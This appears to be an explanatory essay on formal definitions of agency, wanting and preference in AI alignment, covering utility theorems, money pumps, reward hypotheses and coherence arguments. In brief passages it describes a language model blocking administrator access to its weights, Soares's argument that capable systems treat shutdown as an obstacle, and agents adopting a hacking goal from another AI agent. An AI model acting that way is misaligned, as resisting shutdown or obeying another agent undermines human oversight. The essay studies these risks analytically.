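# Formal definitions of wanting, agency and preference in AI alignment theory

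## Why define wanting and agency, and what a definition must do

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims people intend for them. Researchers in the field often use everyday words about minds when they ask what a system wants, what it is trying to do, or whether it is an agent. Those in agent foundations, a branch of the field, look for short mathematical definitions to replace these words, much as probability theory replaced loose talk about chance with exact definitions. Several candidate definitions exist, and they differ on which systems count as agents. Comparing them requires common terms, a few awkward test cases and some idea of what a good definition should do.

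### What the definitions are for

Much of the worry about advanced AI depends on what "goal" means. Rohin Shah, in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, sets out the Misspecified Goal argument: very intelligent systems will make long-term plans to reach their goals, and if those goals are even slightly wrong, the systems will work against people. The argument applies only to systems that have goals in the relevant sense, and ordinary English doesn't settle which systems do. Will Petillo, introducing an interview with the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, says that imprecise language lets anyone discuss what it means to have goals, or whether wanting things leads to seeking power, but also makes these questions intractable.

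*Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey inviting mathematicians into the field, gives a more practical case. The same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal, and a drone with a friendly goal still does harm if its map marks a highway as the delivery address. To check such a machine, someone has to say what its goal is and what it believes. Levine grants that a calculator has no goals beyond its operator's, but he thinks we can no longer say the same of AI agents. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, hundreds of agents took up the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent, not from a human.

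Alignment researchers would most like to detect goals that nobody wrote down. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe detecting goal-directedness as a search for unspecified objectives, and give the example of a language model that tries to block administrator access to its own weights. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, gives two further uses for a theory of agency. A theory that identifies agents without first assuming their goals would help researchers study how evolution and machine learning can produce agents by accident. An AI that learns human values also has to treat humans as agents and work out what they want.

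Kosoy's main reason for wanting a mathematical theory of agents is that researchers could use it to build models in which a given AI design is provably aligned or provably unaligned. They could then argue about the model's assumptions, as cryptographers do. She admits that such proofs have limits, since a proof about a protocol doesn't stop anyone from choosing their birthday as a password. She also doubts that experiments alone can show how results carry over to new scales and architectures. And she expects a theory to supply useful vocabulary, just as the words "heat" and "entropy" help engine designers who never do the calculations.

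She goes further, arguing that if nobody understands some aspect of agency, an AI that lacks it is probably too weak to protect humanity. An AI that has it, for reasons nobody can explain, is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target. Her argument depends mostly on this second claim, which is contestable. People bred friendly dogs for thousands of years without a theory of canine motivation, although a dog's mistakes do far less harm than a powerful AI's could.

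### The basic terms, with a two-button machine

In a simple example, a box has a left button, a right button and a lamp. A program makes three button presses, and the lamp flashes green or red after each one. Each press is an action and each flash is an observation. The *history* is the sequence of actions and observations so far, such as (left, green, left, green). A *policy* is a rule that takes the history and gives the next action, or a probability for each action. "Always press left" is a policy.

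An *environment* is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next observation, based on the history and the latest action. Suppose there are only two possible environments. In the steady box, left always gives green and right always gives red. In the swapping box, right gives green on the first press, and the buttons swap outcomes after every press.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome or complete history, with higher numbers for better ones. In this example, the utility is the number of green flashes. We can also treat each green flash as a *reward* of 1, where a reward is a number received at a single step. The utility is then the sum of the rewards.

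The program isn't told which box it faces, so it starts with a *prior*, the set of probabilities it gives to the possible environments before it has observed anything. One way to choose a prior uses *description complexity*, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. The swapping box takes a slightly longer program than the steady box because it has to count the presses. Suppose the steady box takes 10 bits and the swapping box takes 12. If each environment gets a weight of 2^−K, the steady box gets four times the weight of the swapping box, so their prior probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The Solomonoff prior does roughly this for every computable environment, and it is the standard way to make Occam's razor exact.

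The policy "always left" collects three green flashes in the steady box and one in the swapping box, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. A second policy also starts with left and stays with left after a green flash, but after a red one it presses left and then right. It collects three green flashes in the steady box and two in the swapping box, so its expected utility is 2.8, the highest any policy can achieve. It does better than "always left" because it learns from the first press, when a red flash rules out the steady box. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, applies the same calculation with a Solomonoff prior over all computable environments.

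It is harder to go in the other direction and infer the utility function from the presses alone. Even an apparently aimless program that presses left, right, left whatever the lamp does is a perfect maximiser of the utility function that assigns 1 to every history with exactly those presses and 0 to the rest. Kosoy makes the general point that for any policy, one can write down a utility function that rewards following precisely that policy, which makes the policy optimal under any prior. Defining an agent as a system that maximises a utility function therefore does not exclude any system.

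### Four test systems

A stone does nothing, and hardly anyone would say that it wants anything. The trouble is that it does nothing perfectly. Credit it with the goal of lying still and it never makes a mistake. Other goals can cause trouble too. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a "cheese-craving stone" in a maze that has cheese in it. The stone cannot move, so random behaviour and the best available behaviour come to the same thing, and a careless formula that scores how closely behaviour matches the best behaviour for a goal will rate the stone an ideal cheese-seeker. (They concede that the measure they are criticising may escape, because under it no system is goal-directed towards something it cannot affect.)

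A thermostat is a harder case. It senses the temperature and brings the room back to 20 degrees after someone opens a window. The philosopher Daniel Dennett was willing to apply his intentional stance to thermostats, which means predicting what they do by treating them as having beliefs and desires. Yet the mechanism can be described in one line. And as Levine points out, if someone wires the thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will keep cooling a room that is already too cold.

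A chess engine that searches looks like a clear case of an agent that wants something, since it has a model of the board, examines sequences of moves and picks the one that leads to the best position. It is less clear whether it wants to win or to get the highest score on its own evaluation function a dozen moves ahead. Rajcic and Søgaard call this kind of problem granularity, and give the example of winning a tennis match versus winning it by a certain margin. Behaviour often fits both descriptions. The engine also does nothing to stop anyone from pulling out its power cable, so whatever it wants is confined to the game.

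The last system is a lookup table that lists every position along with the move the engine would choose. Nobody could build one for chess, because there are far too many positions, but it is a useful test case. The table has exactly the engine's policy but does no search, and any planning happened when someone filled it in. A definition that refers only to the policy must therefore classify the engine and the table the same way. To distinguish them, a definition can refer to the machinery inside, but then it has to specify which machinery matters. Description complexity doesn't help to distinguish them, because a program can print the whole table by running the engine on every position, so the shortest program for the table is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for the engine.

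### What to ask of a definition

A definition should be simple, because with enough clauses anyone can write one that sorts these four systems as they please. Such a definition won't help classify a fifth. Short definitions can fail too. *Active Inference* (2026) discusses an older definition of an agent as a software system with autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness. It argues that autonomy and goal-directedness, the parts AI researchers kept, don't capture the whole concept of agency. A plainer flaw is that pro-activeness here means goal-directed action, which is what we need to define.

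A definition should agree with common judgement on clear cases. Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman, who surveyed the literature on goal-directedness, borrow Kosoy's idea that intuitions are to philosophy roughly what experimental data are to science. A theory may contradict an intuition only if it fits most of the others. "Maximises some utility function" fails this test because the stone satisfies that definition.

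Agency also seems to come in degrees. Levine compares a thermostat, a chess engine that plans many moves ahead, and a human who chooses and revises goals over decades, and asks what exactly increases from one to the next. One existing measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which an AI system succeeds about half the time. On a suite of software tasks, it had reached about sixteen hours by May 2026. However, the time horizon measures success on benchmark tasks and doesn't define what a goal is.

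A definition must also allow for goals about the world, beyond what the agent observes. The two-button program's utility function counts flashes, which the program observes directly. Suppose instead that each green flash normally accompanies a dose of medicine dropping into a tray next door, and that the program's goal concerns the doses. Fitting a lamp that always flashes green would then do nothing for the goal. AIXI and the standard theory of reinforcement learning (training by reward) define utility on observations. Kosoy thinks this is too narrow, since it is easy to imagine an agent that cares about the number of people with malaria. A partial fix is to replace the goal with its expected value given the observations. But agents with different sensors then have utility functions over different things, so it makes no sense to ask whether their preferences are aligned, which is a serious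 gap in a theory of alignment.

A definition must also allow for agents with limited computation. If only perfect maximisers were agents, the chess engine would not be one, since it plays imperfectly. Even the two-button machine has 128 deterministic policies for three presses and 2^1023, a number with 308 digits, for ten. Some methods avoid trying every policy, but exact planning still takes a lot of computation, and Levine calls the assumption of unbounded compute a serious drawback of the classical picture. AIXI is not computable. Kosoy notes that once an environment contains irreversible steps, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard (no known method is efficient in general), and that this holds for a small number of fully deterministic candidate environments.

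Finally, a definition should lead to theorems, meaning consequences that its author did not put in by hand. Kosoy, for example, regards the theorems that derive expected utility from axioms as evidence in its favour, not watertight proof, and puts more weight on the body of work it supports, from control theory to game theory. In an online debate, she defended her own best guess at a theory of agency on the grounds that it is simple, it satisfies natural-seeming desiderata, and it can be used to prove relevant non-trivial theorems. She then invited her opponent to name a theory that did as well.

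### Forward from intuitions or backward from risk

"Natural-seeming" leaves much open, and researchers have argued about where the desiderata should come from. Shimi described two approaches. The forward approach is to collect intuitions about goals and agents, turn them into tests, look for a definition that passes, and only then check whether the arguments about AI risk hold for systems that meet it. The backward approach is to start with the risk arguments, ask which property of a system they depend on, and use that property as the definition.

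Shimi tried the backward approach and gave it up. He worked through Stephen Omohundro's argument that almost any goal leads an AI system to the same intermediate aims, such as improving itself and becoming more rational. The argument's reason for each aim is that a goal-directed system does things that clearly make it better at reaching its goal. This reasoning uses the ordinary notion of pursuing a goal, which the forward approach was already trying to formalise. Shimi thought the same was true of every risk argument he knew that relied on goal-directedness, so working backward left him with the same notion to formalise.

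Shimi and his co-authors' own survey contains at least one counterexample, in which the backward approach does add something to the list. They found that alignment researchers expect a goal-directed system to consider the long-term consequences of its actions, whereas for Dennett, or in the neuroscience of goals and habits, a system with short-term aims is just as goal-directed. They trace the extra requirement to arguments about safety, several of which only work over long timescales.

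Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, questioned the distinction between the forward and backward approaches. The forward approach needs intuitions. If they concern only humans, they will miss much that matters, and if they concern superintelligent machines, the approach hardly differs from the backward one. Shimi agreed, and wrote that the distinction had felt "shakier by the day", but he still prefers to find a core concept first and fit it to alignment afterwards. Another commenter worried that working in that order might lead researchers to reject, on the basis of their intuitions, a definition that would have served the risk arguments well. On this view, intuitions should guide the search but should not be grounds for rejecting a definition. That seems right for borderline cases like the thermostat, but it's harder to accept for the stone.

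### Whether agency has a definition at all

Ngo's deeper objection is that we shouldn't expect agency to have a formal definition, any more than "table" or "democracy" does. He would treat it as a loose cluster of traits, work out which ones are useful to include, and then do the same for each trait. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate, traces the phrase "realism about rationality" to Ngo in September 2018. He meant the mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum has a simple equation, mass times velocity. Fitness matters throughout biology, but no biologist can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness, because it depends on almost everything about the organism and its surroundings.

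Kosoy answers that agency belongs with probability and computational complexity, which have simple mathematical theories. Those theories came long after people began using the ideas. Gamblers and insurers had calculated odds for centuries before Kolmogorov published his axioms in 1933, and mathematicians followed step-by-step procedures long before Turing defined computation in 1936. As for organisms, she replies that the ones on Earth are arbitrary points in the space of possible organisms, so we shouldn't expect a neat equation for any of them. A general theory of agents might be simple even if every actual agent is complicated.

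The history shows that a concept can go without a definition for a long time and still turn out to have one, but it doesn't show that agency is such a concept. "Democracy" has gone undefined for longer than probability did. Ngo accepts computational learning theory, the mathematics of what algorithms can learn from data, as some evidence for Kosoy's side, but he doubts that it mattered much to the success of deep learning. Kosoy claims only that it played a minor role in that success.

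*We are confused about agency*, an essay from the agent foundations community, raises a narrower doubt. It accepts expected utility for ideal agents but doubts that agents with limited computation have a clean theory. It compares agency to life, which has general principles, such as evolution, but also a great variety of mechanisms. One commenter replied that a theory of limited agents should become the theory of ideal agents as the limits are relaxed. That is a fair test for such a theory but, as the essay's author answered, no reason to think one exists. Another commenter observed that people could have said the same about biology before Darwin.

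Rajcic and Søgaard hold that goal-directedness is not an objective property, and that any measure of it only captures how well a formal model fits a system. They don't think a formula can tell us, for example, whether someone who wants cheese with olives, but not cheese alone, wants cheese. Even if they are right, a definition can still be useful, because two people who apply the same model to the same system will at least get the same answer.

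In the 1930s, Church, Gödel and Turing defined computation in quite different ways, and mathematicians were persuaded because all the definitions turned out to describe the same class of functions. Proposed definitions of agency still differ on whether a thermostat is an agent. It counts as one under Dennett's approach, but not under any definition that requires an internal search.

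## Preference as an ordering of outcomes

Economists define wanting in terms of a *preference relation*, a ranking that specifies whether one option is at least as good as another for an agent. They derive everything else about the agent's wants from this ranking. Alignment researchers usually have this definition in mind when they call an agent a utility maximiser.

A ranking of outcomes isn't always enough for an agent to choose between actions when their results are uncertain. *Values*, an introductory page on agent foundations, gives the example of an agent that can go left and keep the world as it is, or go right and get either a good outcome or a bad one. The agent ranks good above neutral and neutral above bad, but it can't choose a direction unless it can also compare gambles.

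### From rankings to numbers

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern extended the ranking to lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. They put four conditions on it:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries L and M, the agent finds L at least as good as M, or M at least as good as L. If both hold, it is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
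- Independence: mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which of them the agent prefers.
- Continuity: if L is at least as good as M and M is at least as good as N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.

Their theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

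*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives a compact version of the proof, which constructs the utility function. Suppose a chess player prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss. We assign the win a utility of 1 and the loss a utility of 0. By continuity, the player is indifferent between a certain draw and a gamble that wins with some probability p and otherwise loses. The utility of a draw is then p. By independence, we can replace every draw in a lottery with this gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single probability of winning. The player prefers the lottery with the higher probability of winning.

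The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary, so the function is unique only up to replacing u with au + b, where a is positive. Chess tournaments score a win, draw and loss as 1, ½ and 0, and scoring them 10, 5 and 0 would describe the same preferences. Football's 3, 1 and 0 would describe different preferences, because a player with those utilities would give up a certain draw for any chance of winning above one third, while a player with the chess utilities would need a chance above one half. Ratios of differences in utility are therefore meaningful, but the zero and the unit are not, so the theorem does not support the claim that one agent wants a thing twice as much as another agent does.

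The utility function in this result summarizes preferences the player already has, so the player needn't calculate any expected utilities. In a world without chance, the independence and continuity axioms place no constraint on preferences, and for a finite list of options the theorem reduces to the observation that the options can be ranked from worst to best.

### Money pumps

The usual argument for satisfying these axioms is that an agent that violates them will lose things it values. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 coin for any swap it likes. It starts with A and 10 coins. A trader offers C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and the agent accepts each time. It now holds A again but has only 7 coins. After two more rounds, it has 1 coin left.

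The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) makes the same argument with a stamp collector and states two assumptions behind it. The first is that stamps and money can be combined into packages that the agent can compare. The second is that, however much the agent has already paid, the next swap is always worth some further fee to her. A collector who stops caring about stamps when she runs short of money loses only a limited amount.

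The simple pump also depends on the agent not looking ahead. Suppose the agent knows that three offers are coming and that a refusal ends the trading. At the second offer it holds C and 9 coins. It can work out that if it accepts, it will also accept the third offer and end up with A and 7 coins. It prefers C to A, so it refuses, having paid once for a swap it wanted. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson therefore looks for pumps that work even on agents who know the whole sequence of offers in advance. He finds arguments he considers compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for continuity.

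Gustafsson aims to show that rationality requires the axioms, but alignment researchers need to predict whether advanced AI systems will satisfy them. Levine suggests a way to connect the two. If agents with cyclic preferences keep getting poorer, competition may over time favour agents that act as if they maximised something, even if nobody designed them to. This is a reasonable expectation when somebody is actually trading against the agent, but it is weaker when nobody exploits the inconsistency.

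### Beliefs and utilities from the same preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, which is more reasonable for dice than for most decisions. In 1954 Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences. His agent ranks acts, and an act gives an outcome for each state the world might be in. Someone who would rather win a prize if it rains tomorrow than win the same prize if a fair coin lands heads thinks rain is more likely than not. Savage's axioms extend this to every event, and they yield exactly one probability function together with a utility function unique up to au + b. The uniqueness depends on assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state. An umbrella, for example, is worth more when it rains, so preferring to win one if it rains doesn't show that you think rain is likely.

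Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker changed what the agent ranks. Savage's agent has to have preferences about every imaginable act, including acts that no causal process could carry out. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory the agent ranks propositions, such as "I am promoted" or "I am promoted or nothing changes", and the utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. The agent's own actions are propositions like any others. The price is that preferences no longer fix either the probabilities or the utilities. Here are two employees who face the same three possibilities:

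| | Promotion | No change | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employee: probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| First employee: utility | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Second employee: probability | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Second employee: utility | 2/3 | 0 | −2 |

The second employee is more optimistic and dreads dismissal more, yet both employees rank every proposition about the three possibilities in the same order. For example, "promotion or no change" has utility 0.5 for the first and 0.4 for the second, and both put it between promotion and no change. The rankings match because probability multiplied by utility is the same for both employees in every column, so a higher probability exactly offsets a smaller utility. The ambiguity disappears only if utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. This is awkward for alignment. The drone in the previous section might be dangerous because of its goal or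 because of its map, and on this theory even a complete list of an agent's preferences may not be enough to tell which.

### Agents that can't compare

Completeness is the axiom most people would give up first. Some outcomes that a person can't compare at first become comparable after more thought or information, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes outcomes that a person may never be able to compare, such as the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

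Slightly improving one option distinguishes a gap from indifference. In an example from the philosopher Elliott Thornley's essay *There are no coherence theorems*, someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, they would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, there is a gap. Having to choose when offered both doesn't rule out a gap, because the choice can be arbitrary.

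Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that part of the theorem holds without completeness. There is still a utility function that gives L a higher expected utility than M whenever the agent prefers L to M, but L can also have the higher expected utility when the agent has no preference. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok restored a two-way match in 2004 by using a set of utility functions. The agent finds L at least as good as M exactly when L's expected utility is at least as high as M's under every function in the set. Suppose the set has two functions. One gives the egg 10 and the album 5, the other gives the egg 5 and the album 10, and an extra dollar adds 0.1 in both. The two functions rank the egg and the album in opposite orders, and adding a dollar to the egg changes neither ranking, so the agent has no preference in either case. The average of the two functions is a utility function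 of Aumann's kind. It gives the egg with the dollar 7.6 and the album 7.5, although the agent prefers neither.

Incomplete preferences can be formalized coherently, but they may leave a capable agent open to exploitation. In the standard money pump, the agent starts with A, is offered B in exchange, and is then offered A−, a slightly worse version of A, in exchange for B. The agent prefers A to A− but has a preferential gap between B and each of them, so it may accept both trades and end up with A− when it could have kept A.

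Thornley replies that the agent need not do this, because it can adopt a policy of never choosing an option if it strictly prefers one it has already turned down. After trading A for B, it refuses to trade B for A−. Since it has no preference between B and A−, refusing doesn't go against its preferences. He also proves that the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backward from the last of them. Roughly, such an agent would move on to the next stage only if an option there was no worse than any of the options it was giving up, so it always has an acceptable option left.

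Thornley also disputes a broader claim that he finds in about fifteen years of writing on AI safety, that theorems show an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. None of the theorems usually cited establishes this claim. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Jeffrey and Bolker are not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that certain beliefs lead to a guaranteed loss on a set of bets, so they constrain beliefs but not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other axioms also assume completeness, as Thornley notes.

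Thornley's policy defeats one of the critics' objections, which is the standard money pump again: a trader could swap the agent across each gap in its preferences in whichever direction completes a profitable cycle, since the agent has no reason to object. A better objection is that an agent that has resolved always to choose B over A− is hard to distinguish from one that has started to prefer B to A−. The resolution does differ from a preference, because it binds the agent only after it has turned down A, and a second agent with the same preferences that never had A can still take either. But every option an agent turns down adds another constraint, so a long-lived agent's choices might come to look much like those of an agent with a complete ranking. Critics also asked for a concrete example of a powerful and economically useful system for which incomplete preferences would be sensible.

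Whether capable agents must have complete preferences matters for AI design. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a blogger's response to Gustafsson's book, says that some proposals for AI systems that don't resist being shut down rely on incomplete preferences. Roughly, an agent with a gap in its preferences between being switched off early and being switched off late has no reason to give anything up to change the time. If every capable agent had to fill its gaps, such designs wouldn't last. Thornley's argument seems to me enough to show that agents don't have to fill them to avoid money pumps, although it leaves open what training will produce.

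### Preferring the coin flip

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, rejects the independence axiom. In a 2022 series of posts on what he calls geometric rationality, he defends agents that sometimes strictly prefer to randomise, which an agent that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms never does.

Suppose a couple must move to one of two cities. One partner gets a utility of 1 from the first city and 0 from the second, and the other partner gets the reverse. They score each plan by the geometric mean of their expected utilities, which is the square root of the product. Either city for certain scores 0 because one partner's utility is 0. A coin flip between the cities gives each partner an expected utility of ½, so it scores ½. The couple is therefore indifferent between the two cities but strictly prefers the coin flip to both. This violates independence, which implies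 that if the cities are equally good, a coin flip between them is exactly as good as a coin flip between the second city and itself, which is just the second city.

The preference seems quite sensible for a couple, and Garrabrant thinks it can also be sensible for one agent with several parts to satisfy. The obvious objection is that once the coin has picked the first city, that city is certain and scores 0, so another flip looks attractive. A couple who acted on this would keep paying to flip again forever. They can avoid this by sticking to the plan that was best before the flip, much as Thornley's agent sticks to its policy about options it has turned down.

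A defender of independence can instead redescribe the outcomes, so that "the first city after a fair flip" is a different and better outcome than "the first city because one of us insisted". That restores the axiom, but the same method works for any apparent violation. The cyclic trader could claim that A acquired in exchange for B differs from the A it started with. If we may divide outcomes that finely, the axioms exclude very little.

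### When a preference is a sum of rewards

Reinforcement learning uses a special case of von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework in which utility is always a sum of rewards. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that everything we mean by goals and purposes fits this special case. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) set out to find exactly which preferences fit it.

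They start with preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories. If these preferences satisfy the four axioms, there is a utility function on histories, and a version of the hypothesis follows immediately. If the reward for each step is the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far, the rewards add up to the utility. But such a reward may depend on the entire history, and engineers normally want a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action.

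For that, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Each possible step t has a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1. If we put the step t in front of two histories A and B, the agent's preference between them must keep its direction and shrink to γ(t) times its former strength. (The strength of a preference makes sense here without utilities. If the agent is indifferent between a coin flip over A and D and a coin flip over B and C, it prefers A to B by as much as it prefers C to D.) Their theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that

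u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h),

with the empty history at 0. The reward is unique up to a positive scale factor. The discount comes out of the preferences and isn't a setting for the engineer to choose. If γ is always 1 the utility is a plain sum, and the agent doesn't mind which of two histories a given step delays.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had found a similar theorem. They require only that the past never reverses a comparison between futures, and from this they derive a reward and a positive multiplier that may exceed 1. To get an undiscounted sum of rewards, they need a stronger axiom, additivity, which roughly means that the agent can improve each part of a history separately.

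Some simple goals fail these tests. Suppose the two-button machine of the previous section has a broken lamp, and its goal is to press two different buttons in two presses, in either order. To prefer left-right to left-left, it must get a higher reward for right than for left, but to prefer right-left to right-right, it must get a higher reward for left. No Markov reward can meet both requirements, whatever the discount. Bowling and colleagues trace an example with the same structure to a violation of the fifth axiom. Letting the machine observe its previous press solves the problem, because the reward can then depend on that press.

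Goals with constraints break the original axioms. Suppose a self-driving taxi must be as fast as possible while keeping its expected safety score at 0 or above. Route A has a speed of 1 and a safety score of 0, and route B has a speed of 3 and a safety score of −1. The taxi prefers A because B isn't allowed. Now replace each option with a 50/50 gamble between it and a third route, which has a speed of 0 and a safety score of 1. Both gambles are allowed, and the one with B has a higher expected speed, so the preference reverses and independence fails. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and another in which continuity fails.

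They also discuss an agent that dislikes variance. It receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first reward gives a total of exactly 1. If the agent scores policies by subtracting three times the variance from the average, the first policy scores 0.75 and the second scores 1. The agent therefore prefers the second, which requires remembering the first reward. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and propose adding the missing information to the state. A Markov reward can then produce that policy, but it still can't represent the agent's whole ranking, because the agent also violates independence. It prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0, but an even chance of 1 or a loss of 2 scores −7.25, while an even chance of 0 or a loss of 2 scores −4,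 so the preference reverses.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that writing a goal as a reward excludes goals whose parts can't be compared or measured on one scale. A designer who is unsure how to trade safety against speed has to decide anyway, since any reward function implies some exchange rate between them.

### Every policy maximises something

Besides looking too strict, the definition is far too loose, because the theorem doesn't limit what the utility function can depend on. The construction that made the program pressing left, right, left a perfect maximiser works for any deterministic policy. It assigns a history utility 1 if every action in it is the one the policy would take at that point, and 0 otherwise, so the policy scores 1 in every environment. Randomised policies also count as maximisers, since every policy maximises a function that gives all histories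 the same utility.

So the stone is a maximiser, and so is the trader who lost 3 coins by trading in a circle, since one such function gives 1 to exactly those trades. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that, for this reason, no record of behaviour can show that an agent is incoherent. To call the trader's losses a mistake, we have to assume that the trader cares about coins and stamps and not about the sequence of swaps.

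Limiting the agent to sums of rewards doesn't solve the problem. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that if a policy depends only on the current state, a reward of +1 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other makes that policy optimal. The stone's policy meets this condition, so the stone still counts as maximizing a sum of rewards, even though the restriction excluded a program that presses two different buttons.

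Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, used the construction against a common argument for AI risk, which says that advanced systems will avoid dominated strategies, so they will maximise expected utility and therefore pursue goals in the way that makes AI dangerous. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply by Ronny Fernandez, reduces Shah's case to two premises: every behaviour maximises some utility function, and not every behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. Fernandez accepts this as technically sound, but thinks it overlooks an important link between coherence and goals. Shah claims only that the theorems alone don't show that advanced AI will pursue goals dangerously, not that it will lack goals or be safe.

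Katja Grace responds to Shah's point in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She accepts that a creature twitching at random is maximising the utility of twitching in just that way. But she argues that a system that already cares about several things, and pursues them inconsistently, could get more of them by making its choices consistent, so it is under some pressure to become more goal-directed. This seems right for systems that already have something like goals. The twitching creature is under no such pressure, so the argument still needs a separate account of what having a goal is.

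Another response is to restrict what utility functions may be about. John Wentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, considers a deterministic world and an agent that cares only about the state at some final time. Now behaviour can be inconsistent. Suppose an agent can reach either a red room or a blue room from the hall, and also from the garden. If it goes to the red room from the hall and to the blue room from the garden, it isn't maximising any strict ranking of where it ends up. (It might be indifferent between the rooms, so we also have to exclude indifference, or the constant function returns.)

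Defining preferences only over final states rules out some real goals. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe that only the final result matters in chess and tennis, whereas the performance itself matters in gymnastics and figure skating. Someone who wants to win an election honestly also cares how she wins, but under this definition she would have no preference between winning honestly and winning by stuffing the ballot boxes.

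Some defenders of the original argument appeal to training. Developers train AI systems on results, and a system that spent its effort running in circles would score badly, so training should remove any preference for doing so. This may well be correct, but the argument then depends on the premise that training makes systems care about results. The coherence theorems describe only how such a system would weigh one result against another.

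A penalty on complex utility functions can exclude random behaviour, but not inaction. The all-purpose utility function contains a copy of the policy, so it takes about as many bits to describe as the policy does. For a machine that twitches at random for a million steps, with two possible movements at each step, that is around a million bits, and a definition that allowed only short utility functions would exclude it. But "do nothing" is a very short policy, and a very short utility function can reward it. A complexity penalty therefore needs a further test of whether the behaviour achieves anything that a simple policy would not.

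Nobody quoted above applies this definition to the four test systems, but the results follow directly from it. If any utility function on histories is allowed, the stone, the thermostat, the chess engine and the lookup table all count as agents that want something, and each wants to do exactly what it does. If the function may depend only on the final result, and must rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, the engine is no longer a maximiser, because it sometimes loses from positions that perfect play would win. The lookup table makes the same moves, so it fails too. The thermostat passes if its room always ends up as close to 20 degrees as its heater can bring it. The stone still maximises every utility function, because it can reach only one final state.

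## Wanting as reaching the same outcome despite obstacles

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, says that a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many different obstacles. Unlike a ranking of outcomes, this definition can exclude the stone. Soares thinks we might start to talk about a blender's goals if, when filled with oranges, it spat them out, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. He makes no claim about what goes on inside the system. A chess engine that wins however its opponent moves wants checkmate in this sense, whether or not anything in it resembles a human desire.

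Soares was answering people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much. He claims that this is more or less the same fact as the models of the time being poor at long tasks, such as large engineering projects or a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing. Long real-world projects keep running into surprises. A system that switched to a new target after each one would rarely finish, so a system that does finish must keep returning to the same target, and that is all he means by wanting. He admits that the point is nearly a tautology. He also thinks, with less argument, that the target needn't be the one its developers trained it on. For example, early humans behaved as if they wanted to spread their genes as widely as possible, but their descendants invented birth control.

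From there Soares concludes that a capable enough system will treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle. This is not true by definition, since a chess engine can counter everything its opponent does on the board and still do nothing to stop someone unplugging it. Success at long tasks shows that a system can overcome the kinds of obstacle those tasks contain, which may or may not include human interference. An engineering agent that has to work around crashed servers and refused permissions gets practice with obstacles much closer to human interference than those a chess engine faces.

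### How small a target

Eliezer Yudkowsky, from whom Soares took the blender, had already proposed a way to put a number on something similar in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). List the possible outcomes, rank them by the system's preferences, and find what fraction are at least as good as the one that happened. The system's *optimisation power* is

−log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes).

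The best of 1,024 outcomes scores 10 bits, and the second best of eight scores 2. Each extra bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached.

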